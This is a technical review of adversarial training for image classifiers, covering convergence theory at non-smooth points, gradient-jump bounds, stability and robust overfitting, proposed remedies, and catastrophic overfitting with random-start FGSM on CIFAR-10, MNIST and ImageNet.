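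Deep networks don't have convex losses, but their adversarial loss φ is sometimes weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. Suppose, as in the bound of Liu and colleagues, that the parameter gradient at each fixed attack changes by at most A per unit of movement in θ. Then adding (A/2)‖θ‖² makes the loss at every fixed attack convex. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is weakly convex no matter how many attacks tie or how large the budget is.

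Under this condition, training with one maximiser at a time still approaches near-stationary points, meaning points close to one where φ has a subgradient near zero. In the |θ| example, the run that alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 has already reached such points, because both are within 0.05 of θ = 0, where zero is a subgradient.

To prove convergence, we track a smoothed version of φ called the Moreau envelope, which some training methods minimise directly:

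$$E(\theta)=\min_z\ \varphi(z)+A\|z-\theta\|^2$$

Let d be the distance from θ to the minimising z. At that z, φ has a subgradient of length 2Ad, so a small d means that θ is near-stationary. One step against the gradient at any maximiser gives

$$E(\theta-\eta g)\ \le\ E(\theta)-2A^2\eta\,d^2+A\eta^2G^2$$

The envelope E falls whenever d² is greater than ηG²/(2A), although φ itself may rise. Cross-entropy is never negative, so E can't fall forever, and d² must become small on average. If η is proportional to 1/√K, the average of d² over K steps also shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A small d² doesn't guarantee a low final loss, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer can also be near-stationary.

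### Where the convergence argument fails for deep networks

ReLUs break weak convexity as well as Danskin's assumptions. Weak convexity allows kinks where the slope jumps up, but not kinks where it drops, because no multiple of ‖θ‖² can offset a sudden drop. Networks with smooth activation functions avoid this problem, but the constant A may still grow with the weights because each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it. A fixed A is therefore realistic only while the weights stay bounded.

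Batch normalisation causes another difficulty when it uses statistics from the current batch, because changing one image then alters the network's output for the others. The training formula assumes that the worst attack on a batch consists of the worst attack on each image separately, and this no longer holds.

The theorem best supports ordinary PGD training for smooth networks without batch normalisation, where DDi also had the advantage. Both methods have theoretical support in that setting, and a step that raises the adversarial loss doesn't by itself determine which will train faster. Neither theoretical argument fully applies to ReLU networks with batch normalisation, where PGD did better.

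Averaging may explain part of PGD's success there. Training usually combines gradients from many images and, with momentum, from many steps. Suppose that 128 images share the loss in the two-parameter example and that each attack ends at 1 or −1 at random. The average gradient is then (0.5, m), where m is the average of the 128 endpoints. The step lowers f if m is between −0.25 and 0.25, which happens more than 99% of the time. Averaging over the batch therefore has much the same effect as DDi's weighted average, without extra computation. This works only if the images have similar kinks and their attacks fall on different sides of them.

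Experiments by Mądry and colleagues support the method as a whole. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it dropped sharply on CIFAR-10 when they reduced the learning rate. We would expect such a drop if the parameters had been jumping across kinks, but noise from the choice of images in each batch can also cause one, and we can't tell from the curves which was responsible. The curves also show only a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

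### Steps based on attacks that miss the maximum

So far we have assumed that the search finds a true maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply without one, but adds that adversarial training seems to work well in practice, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

The convergence argument for convex losses can tolerate some error in the attack. If the attack's loss is within e of the true maximum at every step, the best adversarial loss reached is within RG/√K + e of the minimum, instead of RG/√K. The bound depends on the gap in loss and not on distance, so attacks from different starts can give useful training steps even when they are far from each other and from every maximiser. But e must be small, and similar losses across many runs don't prove that it is, since all the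 runs may have missed the same maximum.

When e is large, a training step can go in the wrong direction even though φ has an ordinary gradient. In the two-pixel example at c = 2, the loss at the best attack has a derivative of 0.1 with respect to c, so training should lower c. But 45% of random starts lead to the worse corner, where the derivative is −0.1 and training raises c. Averaged over starts, the derivative is only 0.01, so c falls at a tenth of the proper rate. Restarts help here, since three starts all lead to the worse corner only 9% of the time. They can't help at an exact tie, because both attacks have the same loss.

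A poor attack can also produce no training step. In the squared-loss example of Liang and colleagues, an attack at x′ = 0 gets stuck, which stops training. At θ = 1, the loss is flat below zero, so the same happens from any start there, but starts above zero lead to the maximiser. With a new random start at each step, training therefore makes progress on about half of its steps.

Mądry and colleagues anticipated the problem of local maxima and proposed a weaker guarantee. Around a local maximum, they consider a smaller set of allowed changes in which that attack gives the highest loss. They argue that the training step then lowers the worst loss within this smaller set. If several changes in the set tie for the highest loss, the same condition on angles as before must hold, but only for those changes.

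Even when the condition holds, a step that lowers the worst loss within the smaller set may not lower it over the full budget. In the two-parameter example, suppose the attacker can choose only δ between 0.5 and 1. The step based on δ = 1 lowers the worst loss in that range from 0.5 to 0.425 but raises the worst loss over the whole interval to 0.575. The smaller set also depends on where the attack ended, so it can change at every training step. Even if each step lowers the worst loss within its own set, the adversarial loss may not fall.

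## How abrupt gradient changes affect convergence and overfitting

If the best attack on an image switches between two training steps, the parameter gradient can change sharply even though the parameters have barely moved. Most proofs that gradient descent converges assume that this never happens, and so do many proofs that a model will do about as well on new images as on its training images. Liu and colleagues bound how large the change can be, and later work on convergence and overfitting builds on their bound.

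### Deriving the bound

Let δ₁ be a best attack on an image at the parameters θ₁, and δ₂ a best attack at θ₂. To compare the gradients of the adversarial loss φ at the two points, we add and subtract the gradient at θ₂ under the old attack δ₁:

$$\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,\delta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2,\delta_1)\big]+\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2,\delta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2,\delta_2)\big]$$

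Only the parameters differ in the left bracket, so its length is at most A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Only the attack differs in the right bracket, so its length is at most B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖. The two attacks are at most 2ε apart, which gives the constant term 2εB.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, work out what this means for a single training step. Write J for 2εB, the largest jump that the bound allows, and g for the gradient at the current parameters. A step with learning rate η changes the adversarial loss by at most

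$$-\eta\|g\|^2+\tfrac12A\eta^2\|g\|^2+\eta J\|g\|$$

For a smooth loss, J is zero, and a small enough step against any nonzero gradient always lowers the loss. When J is above zero, the inequality guarantees a decrease only if g is longer than J. For the loss |θ|, J is 2 and the gradient has length 1, so the inequality never guarantees a decrease. This is true even at θ = 100, where a small step does lower the loss, because the inequality doesn't account for the distance to the nearest kink.

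*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) sums a similar inequality over a whole training run. If no gradient has norm greater than G, the resulting upper bound on the average squared gradient norm includes a term of about JG, which does not vanish with longer training.

### When the best attack moves continuously

Kanai and colleagues object that a bound permitting a jump doesn't prove that one occurs. Replacing ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ by 2ε leaves out the fact that the attacker chooses δ in response to θ. If the best attack moves by at most C for each unit that θ moves, the right bracket is at most BC‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The gradient then changes by at most A + BC for each unit that θ moves, and the bound no longer has a constant term.

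The objection is correct, but some models, such as the one-parameter classifier of Liu and colleagues, do have a jump of the full size, in this case at θ = 0. For networks, Kanai and colleagues find two cases in which the attack moves continuously.

When the attack is at a local maximum inside the budget, the input gradient there is zero. Suppose the loss also curves downward in every input direction, so that every eigenvalue of the input Hessian is at most −c for some positive c. Moving θ by one unit shifts the input gradient by at most B, and the attack has to move by at most B/c to bring it back to zero. The parameter gradient therefore changes locally by at most A + B²/c per unit. The loss aδ − δ² from the single-pixel examples reaches this bound exactly. Its curvature is −2, so c = 2, while B = 1 and A = 0, which makes the bound 1/2. Its adversarial loss is a²/4, whose slope a/2 changes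 by 1/2 per unit of a.

The strongest attack can also lie on the edge of an L2 budget, where the input gradient usually isn't zero because the loss would keep rising past the edge. Kanai and colleagues add the budget to the equations with a Lagrange multiplier, which gives a matrix that combines the curvature of the loss with the curvature of the edge. They require the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least c and its determinant to have the sign that marks a maximum. The local constant is again A + B²/c.

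This proof requires a twice-differentiable norm, so it doesn't apply to L∞. An L∞ attack can still stay in place when θ changes slightly. If the best attack is at a corner of the budget and no entry of the input gradient is zero, a small enough change in θ doesn't change the sign of any entry. The attack then stays at that corner, and the local constant is A, as it is for linear classifiers between sign changes.

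The constant B²/c has an awkward consequence. Many defences try to flatten the loss around each image, which makes the curvature c smaller and so can make B²/c larger. To see how, take the loss aδ − kδ² with a budget of 0.1 and reduce k:

| k | Values of a for which the best attack is inside the budget | Change in slope per unit of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 5 |
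| 0.01 | −0.002 to 0.002 | 50 |
| 0 | only a = 0, where all attacks tie | jumps by 0.2 |

The slope of the adversarial loss rises from −0.1 to 0.1 in every row. As the loss gets flatter, this rise happens over a narrower range until it becomes a kink. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this might explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training. But the effect depends on how the loss becomes flat. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.1 divides A, B and c by ten, so A + B²/c also falls to a tenth.

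These results apply to a single peak of the loss as the parameters change. If a different peak becomes higher, the best attack jumps under either norm, as Kanai and colleagues acknowledge. They also conjecture that PGD under an L∞ constraint makes the gradient jump because its projection is discontinuous. However, the projection clips each pixel to a range, which is a continuous operation. The discontinuous part of the update is taking the sign of the gradient.

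### What happens in trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks change abruptly near trained parameters. They shifted a network's parameters by the same distance in opposite directions, to θ + av and θ − av, and ran PGD on the training images at both points. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two input changes for each image and averaged it over the images. When v was a random direction, the attacks stayed very similar and the robust error didn't change. When v was the direction in which the loss curves most, the similarity was much lower and the robust error rose sharply with a. Four repetitions gave nearly identical averages on CIFAR-10, and MNIST showed the same pattern.

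So the best attack can depend strongly on the parameters, but only in some directions. The test doesn't show whether the attack jumps, because a shift along the sharpest direction changes the network's output far more than a random shift of the same length, and an attack that moves quickly but continuously would also end up somewhere else. Repeating the test with a smaller shift size a would separate the two cases. As a shrinks, the similarity would approach its value for unshifted parameters if the attack moves continuously, but would stay lower if it jumps. That value is below 1 because PGD starts at random. The distances that Tashiro and colleagues measured imply a similarity of about 0.78 between two runs on the same CIFAR-10 network.

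Liu and colleagues also recorded the length of the gradient on each batch of images. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger budget ε meant smaller gradients, and the network was slower to leave the region where it started. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but grew with ε in adversarial training, which they took as a sign that the parameters were still oscillating.

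Bouncing across kinks would produce this pattern, as it does for |θ|. A more ordinary explanation is that, even at a smooth minimum, the gradients of individual images cancel only over the whole data set, not within a batch. A network that fits every image has small gradients on every batch, but training with a large budget usually leaves more images badly fitted, so the batch gradients can stay large. Measuring the gradient over all the training images would help to distinguish the two explanations.

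The theorem that Liu and colleagues offer in support doesn't settle it either. It assumes a learning rate of 1/(A√T) for T steps, with T large, and bounds the probability that the gradient is longer than γεB:

$$P\big(\|\nabla\varphi\|>\gamma\varepsilon B\big)<\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}\qquad(\gamma\ge2)$$

This bound is about 5% at γ = 10, but at γ = 2 it is 100%, which rules nothing out. The theorem limits how often long gradients occur but doesn't prove that any do. A long gradient also doesn't mean that training has failed, as the |θ| example showed.

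### How much kinks can slow training down

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with attacks limited by an L∞ budget. If some linear classifier can withstand every such attack, kinks in the adversarial loss don't prevent convergence. For any fixed data set and any constant learning rate, the loss goes to zero roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

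Abrupt gradient changes can delay convergence without limit. For any budget c between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/c, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the adversarial loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on c, whatever the learning rate. If training on this data set continues forever, the loss also rises infinitely often, even between points where it is differentiable. In ordinary training on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step.

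The data set is a single image with one strong pixel and a huge number of weak ones. In a smaller version, the strong pixel is 2, each of 100 weak pixels is 0.1, and the attack budget is 1. An attacker can cancel any weak pixel, so the best weight for each of them is zero. Training starts with all weights at zero, where every attack gives the same loss. The first step uses the gradient at the unaltered image with a learning rate of 0.1, which makes the strong pixel's weight 0.1 and each weak pixel's weight 0.005. The weak weights are tiny, but the attacker can exploit all 100 at once, so the adversarial loss rises from 0.69 to 0.88. Later steps push the weak weights back and forth across zero.

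In this first step, a descent step using the gradient at one tied attack again raises the adversarial loss. A step using the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients, as Latorre and colleagues do in DDi, leaves the weak weights at zero and lowers the loss to 0.67. Convergence is slow because of which gradient is chosen at the kink, even though a good direction exists there.

The construction is also extreme, since for T = 100 it needs 1.6 billion weak pixels, each with a value of 0.000025. An L∞ attack on that many pixels has an L2 length of 40,000c, and the gradients can be correspondingly long.

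A result for L2 attacks shows how much this matters. In 2023, Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training converges for networks with two layers and leaky ReLUs, which output z when z is positive and a fixed fraction of z otherwise. The network can have any width and any bounded starting weights. The data must be linearly separable with a margin γ larger than the L2 budget ν, and the number of training steps grows in proportion to

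$$\frac{(R+\nu)^2}{(\gamma-\nu)^2}$$

where R is the greatest length of any image. For a fixed budget the number of pixels doesn't appear, and the delay that Feng and Paudice found cannot occur. The guarantee has two restrictions. Mianjy and Arora slightly change the loss that the attacker maximises, and for nonlinear networks they count only attacks that cause a mistake by more than a certain margin. But it covers a network with kinks of its own as well as kinks from the attacks, so non-smoothness alone can't be what prevents convergence.

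For deeper networks there are only measurements, and they don't all agree. Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the parameters, and found that they increased with ε. Feng and Paudice tracked the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, while training four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with a squared loss and the full data set at every step. In ordinary training, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays near that value. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted downwards. When they replaced the attacks with random noise, the sharpness followed the ordinary pattern again, so changing the images at each step doesn't alone explain the decline.

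The two findings are compatible, because one compares budgets at the end of training with small batches and the other follows a single run on the full data set. Neither is much evidence about kinks. Feng and Paudice, citing Liu and colleagues among others, hold the attacks fixed when they compute the Hessian, which leaves out any change in the gradient caused by the attack changing. For the loss θδ, sharpness measured this way is zero everywhere, although the adversarial loss |θ| has a kink.

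### Algorithmic stability

Abrupt gradient changes might also affect how a model performs on new images. The argument uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any one training example. A training method is s-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets of n images that differ in a single image, the expected difference between the two trained models' losses on any input is at most s. The expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data is then also at most s.

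For a convex, smooth loss, we can follow the two runs step by step:

1. Both runs start from the same parameters and draw their images in the same order.
2. At most steps they draw an identical image. If the learning rate is at most 1/A, a gradient step on a convex, smooth loss never moves two sets of parameters further apart.
3. About once in n steps they draw the image that differs. If no gradient is longer than G, this adds at most 2ηG to the distance.
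4. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the losses differ by at most 2ηG²T/n.

More training images make this bound smaller. Step 2 does not hold for adversarial training, because the two runs may be on opposite sides of a kink. With the loss |θ| and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step moves parameters of 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18 even though both runs use the same loss.

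According to Xiao and colleagues, a 2021 analysis by Xing and colleagues dealt with this by using a general bound for non-smooth convex losses, which adds a term proportional to ηG√T. Xiao and colleagues criticise the bound because it does not depend on the attack budget. It is the same for a budget close to zero, where adversarial training is nearly ordinary training, as for a budget of 16/255, where models generalise badly.

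Their own bound uses the jump J. Each shared image can now push the runs apart by up to ηJ, so for a convex loss the generalisation gap is at most

$$G\Big(J+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)\eta T,\qquad J=2\varepsilon B$$

The part with J grows with the budget and the number of steps, and more data doesn't reduce it. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the runs, and conclude that robust test accuracy falls with ε at a rate between ε√T and εT. The upper bound is sometimes very loose. In the |θ| example, the next step returns the two runs to 0.01 and −0.01, so the distance never builds up. The bound still adds 0.2 for every step.

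### Does instability explain robust overfitting?

In robust overfitting, a model's accuracy on attacked test images rises and then falls, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Researchers have seen this on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It is rare in ordinary training of the same kinds of network. One explanation comes from the stability bound, where the part with J exists only in adversarial training and grows with every step.

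*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) trained models on CIFAR-10 with four perturbation budgets. Robust accuracy fell sharply late in training for the larger budgets but only mildly at 2/255, which is consistent with a term proportional to ε. Stopping early also helps, which fits a dependence on T because it directly limits T.

A toy experiment with no attacker supports this mechanism. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, estimated the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution by minimising the sum of absolute differences, a convex loss with many kinks. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few random examples at each step. The gap between training and test loss didn't shrink to zero even as the number of samples grew from 10 to 100,000, so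 kinks can cause a gap that more data doesn't remove.

The bound fits the timing of robust overfitting much less well. In the image experiments of the 2024 paper, the learning rate was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, so about 95% of its growth occurs in the first 100 epochs. Yet robust test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 100, just as the bound almost stopped growing. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit and applies to convex losses, but it means that the bound doesn't predict when overfitting starts. Memorisation of difficult images explains the timing better, because a lower learning rate lets the network fit individual images more closely.

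Robust overfitting has several competing explanations besides stability. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* cites work that attributes it to the losses of particular training images and work that attributes it to label noise, then adds an explanation based on the features that networks use to recognise each class. A survey passage in *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists stability alongside the larger amount of data that robust learning needs, the limited expressive power of networks, and the complexity of the representations they learn. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, repeats the claim that the extra term contributes to robust overfitting. Robust overfitting is more severe at large budgets, but this doesn't favour stability over the other explanations, since a larger budget also makes every image harder to fit and lets an attacker hide more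 of what distinguishes the classes.

The 2024 experiments suggest that a shortage of data matters more than kinks. Xiao and colleagues compared SGD with their own stable method, ME-SGD, with and without extra images that another model had labelled. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

| | Adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
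| ME-SGD | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| SGD with extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| ME-SGD with extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The extra images added between 7.5 and 7.6 points in every comparison. The stable method added less than one point with the adversarial loss and about 3.3 with TRADES. The gains were nearly additive, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as support for separating the gap into a part due to instability and a part due to limited data. This support is weak because two unrelated improvements could also be additive.

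Jumps in the gradient plausibly contribute to robust overfitting, but current evidence does not establish that they do. Researchers could test this directly by counting how often the best attack switches during training, changing that number while keeping the budget and the data the same, and checking whether the fall in test accuracy also changes.

### Remedies and what they achieved

Several training methods from 2020 to 2024 can reduce the effect of abrupt gradient changes. Their results are for small images and are not current records. None of the experiments included a count of the network's kinks before and after the method was applied.

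Liu and colleagues start with a small budget and increase it during training. The largest possible jump, 2εB, is then small at first, and the network can leave the starting region before the attacks reach full strength. This also avoids a failure in narrow ReLU networks, where a large initial budget can switch off every unit in a layer, so that the classifier gives the same output for every input. With a linear increase, the robust error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.26% to 55.69%, measured using APGD with cross-entropy loss. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On MNIST, increasing the budget also made training work over a wider range of learning rates, but gradually raising the learning rate instead had no similar benefit.

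This schedule ends at the full budget, so it doesn't remove the kinks in late training. Any lasting benefit must come from reaching a better region of parameter space. Another version resets the budget and learning rate twice and averages the predictions of three saved models, which lowered the error to 49.73%. Most of that gain comes from combining models, since combining three models trained with a constant budget already gave an error of 50.29%.

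Kanai and colleagues smooth the loss itself with EntropySGD, an existing method for ordinary training. It replaces the loss φ(θ) with

$$-\log\int \exp\!\Big(-\varphi(\theta')-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\Big)\,d\theta'$$

Parameters θ′ get more weight if they are close to θ and have a low loss. The gradient of this expression is γ times the difference between θ and the weighted average of θ′. It can't jump, because the average changes continuously with θ. Kanai and colleagues prove this for any non-negative loss, even one that isn't differentiable everywhere. In practice, the program has to estimate the average by sampling nearby parameters.

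EntropySGD raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 48.0% to 49.2%, and accuracy under PGD on SVHN from 53.1% to 59.1%. The networks did worse on attacked training images and better on attacked test images, so they overfit less. But adversarial weight perturbation, which trains against small harmful changes to the weights as well as the images, did slightly better by itself, at 49.9% and 59.3%. That method flattens the loss in parameter space and doesn't specifically target kinks.

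ME-SGD is based on the Moreau envelope, the smoothed loss used earlier to prove convergence, with p/2 in place of A as the weight of the squared distance. For |θ| with p = 10, the envelope is the parabola 5θ² between −0.1 and 0.1, so its slope rises steadily from −1 to 1 instead of jumping, and the minimum stays at zero. The algorithm keeps two copies of the parameters:

1. Train the working copy w with SGD on the adversarial loss, plus a penalty for moving away from the anchor u.
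2. Move u part of the way towards w.
3. Repeat, and use u as the final model.

If p is large enough, the penalty makes the problem in step 1 strongly convex. Replacing one training image then moves its exact solution by at most a multiple of 1/n, even across kinks. The anchor moves along a smooth function, so the usual stability argument applies to it, and the term proportional to ε disappears from the bound. This result requires a sufficiently accurate solution in step 1 and a weakly convex loss, which ReLU networks don't have.

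The experiments also give reason to doubt that smoothing caused the improvement. When Xiao and colleagues trained with ME-SGD, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training. However, moving the anchor all the way to w in step 2, which still minimises the Moreau envelope, performed about the same as SGD and didn't prevent robust overfitting. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from different points in training and has no penalty, did about as well as ME-SGD. Both successful methods use averaging, which would reduce bouncing across kinks but would reduce noise from small batches just as well.

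A different approach changes the attacker. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train on a whole distribution of attacks for each image. The attacker chooses the distribution p to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,\delta)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

where the entropy H(p) is larger for more spread-out distributions. Without it, the attacker could simply put all the probability on one maximiser, which is ordinary adversarial training again. If the attacker could choose any distribution, the entropy term would also remove ties, because there would be exactly one best choice. For the loss θδ with λ = 0.01, the slope of the resulting adversarial loss is −0.80 at θ = −0.05, zero at θ = 0 and 0.80 at θ = 0.05.

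Dong and colleagues model each pixel's change as a Gaussian variable squashed to fit the perturbation budget, and learn its mean and spread. Their version of Danskin's theorem guarantees an ordinary gradient only when the best distribution is unique. Two distributions can still tie, for example when each is centred on a different peak, so an ordinary gradient isn't guaranteed everywhere. On 100 test images, attacks drawn from the learned distributions were on average 1.95 apart in L2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD restarts, and the two kinds of attack were similarly strong.

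Training on these distributions raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.26% to 50.56%, where an image counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all six attacks. With k samples per step, the method takes about k times as long as PGD training, and Dong and colleagues used five. A faster version, in which a second network generates the distributions, reached 50.04%. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with early stopping and a better-tuned penalty on large weights, the advantage under 100-step PGD was only 0.8 points (55.01% against 54.20%). Much of the original gain may therefore have come from reducing overfitting, which simpler methods also do.

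## How the choice of starting point changes training

Most training programs run one attack per image at each training step, from one random start, so the start determines which attack the step uses. If we keep the parameters and the batch of images fixed and repeat the attack from new starts, we get a different parameter gradient each time. Dong and colleagues instead drew five attacks per image at each step.

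### Variance and bias

Suppose an image has one best attack, with parameter gradient g\*. Let g be the gradient that a random start leads to, and ḡ its average over all starts. The expected squared error of the training gradient then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g-g^*\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|g-\bar g\|^2+\|\bar g-g^*\|^2$$

The first part is the variance, the scatter caused by the random start. The second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over every start. (This is the statistical meaning of "bias", not the constant that a network adds to a class score.)

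In the two-pixel example at c = 2, the adversarial loss has a derivative of 0.1 with respect to c. With a step size of 0.04, four ways of running the attack estimate it as follows:

| Attack used for the training step | Average derivative | Bias | Standard deviation | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of one step | 0.004 | −0.096 | 0.084 | 1 |
| One run of five steps | 0.010 | −0.090 | 0.099 | 5 |
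| Three runs of five steps, keeping the highest loss | 0.082 | −0.018 | 0.058 | 15 |
| Three runs of five steps, averaging the gradients | 0.010 | −0.090 | 0.057 | 15 |

Extra steps barely reduce the bias here, because they can't move a run to a different peak. They also raise the variance slightly, because the runs end further apart. Keeping the best of three runs removes most of the bias. Averaging the three gradients doesn't change the bias, and it requires computing three parameter gradients instead of one.

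At the tie, c = 0, keeping the best run can't help, while averaging pulls the derivative towards zero, which is the right answer at that minimum. (DDi chooses the weights of the average instead of making them equal.)

Averaging over a batch also reduces the variance, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the images share. We therefore expect a weak attack to do more harm than a random one.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares similar options for attacks that differ in norm rather than starting point. Training on the worst of three separate attacks, or on all three, reached at most 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the three combined. Training on a single attack that tried a step under each norm and kept the best one each time reached 47.0%, so choosing during the search, not only at the end, can improve robustness.

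A random start can also weaken a short attack. Two steps of ε/2 from the clean image take a pixel to the edge of the budget if its gradient keeps the same sign. From a uniformly random start, only half the pixels reach the edge, and the average change in the harmful direction is 0.75ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two-step PGD and ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was 48.4% without a random start and 45.1% with one. Doubling the step size, which lets every pixel reach the edge, raised it to 48.1%.

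### Catastrophic overfitting

The starting point matters most when training uses a single attack step, since no later step can correct a bad direction. Single-step training takes little compute, because each image needs only one input gradient and one parameter gradient. But the network can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Unlike in robust overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images.

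Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM started from the clean image. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, but afterwards it was almost useless.

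FGSM training permits this because a network can lower the loss at the FGSM attack either by becoming robust or by making its input gradient misleading. For example, suppose the loss for one pixel perturbed by δ, with a budget of 0.1, could be either 1 + 4δ or 1 + 0.9 sin(10πδ). FGSM moves to δ = 0.1 in both cases, where the loss is 1.4 for the first and 1.0 for the second. Training on FGSM would therefore favor the second, although its true maximum is 1.9, at δ = 0.05. PGD with two steps of 0.05 reaches that maximum and stays there, so training on PGD would favor the first.

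### What a random start adds

Wong and colleagues found that a different starting point could prevent the collapse. The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which passes the same batch through the network several times and updates the attack and the parameters together. It then carries the attack over to the next batch, so each new image starts from a change computed for another image. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for that change to suit the new image, and guessed that it helped only because it was not zero.

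They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, averaging over three seeds and evaluating with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Clean image, stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Attack from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Uniformly random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
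| Uniformly random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Uniformly random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD training, for comparison | | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The single-step runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues also checked two small networks with an exact solver, which doesn't depend on an attack search. At ε = 0.1, it verified 96.8% of images for the network trained with FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD, so training with a weak attack can produce real robustness.

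The kind of random start also matters. An older method starts each pixel at plus or minus half the budget and then takes a half-size step. Over ten seeds on MNIST, it gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Uniform starts with a full step gave 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The seed may also affect the initial weights and the order of the images, so this spread doesn't isolate the variance due to the starts.

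### Why the benefit runs out

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of a random start to more diverse perturbations. FGSM from the clean image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε or −ε, so a network might learn to resist only those changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but setting every pixel change in the finished attack to ε or −ε. This should have failed if diversity were essential, but robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and zero for FGSM.

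Their own explanation is that random starts make the attack shorter. After a random start, a step of size α and clipping, the mean squared change per pixel is

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

With α = 1.25ε, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. With α = 2ε, the setting where the random start failed in the table above, it is the full ε. A smaller perturbation keeps the attack closer to the clean image, where FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate.

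The derivation assumes that a pixel's starting point is independent of the sign of its gradient. This assumption is false for the first pixel of the two-pixel example, where one step of 0.04 gives a mean square of 0.0071 instead of the predicted 0.0040. In an image with thousands of pixels, one pixel's starting point should have much less influence on its own gradient.

If length is what counts, a smaller step without any randomness should work just as well, and on CIFAR-10 it did. FGSM from the clean image with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, against 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% for the full step of 8/255. (All three used early stopping.)

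A random start gives FGSM training only limited protection from collapse. Random starts raised the largest perturbation budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. With early stopping, a network trained at 16/255 reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Longer training also removes the benefit. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but didn't prevent it.

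An ImageNet result contradicts the length explanation, which predicts that shorter attacks are safer. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while FGSM from the clean image reached 20.6%. They did not repeat this compute-heavy experiment over several seeds, so the result may come from an unlucky run.

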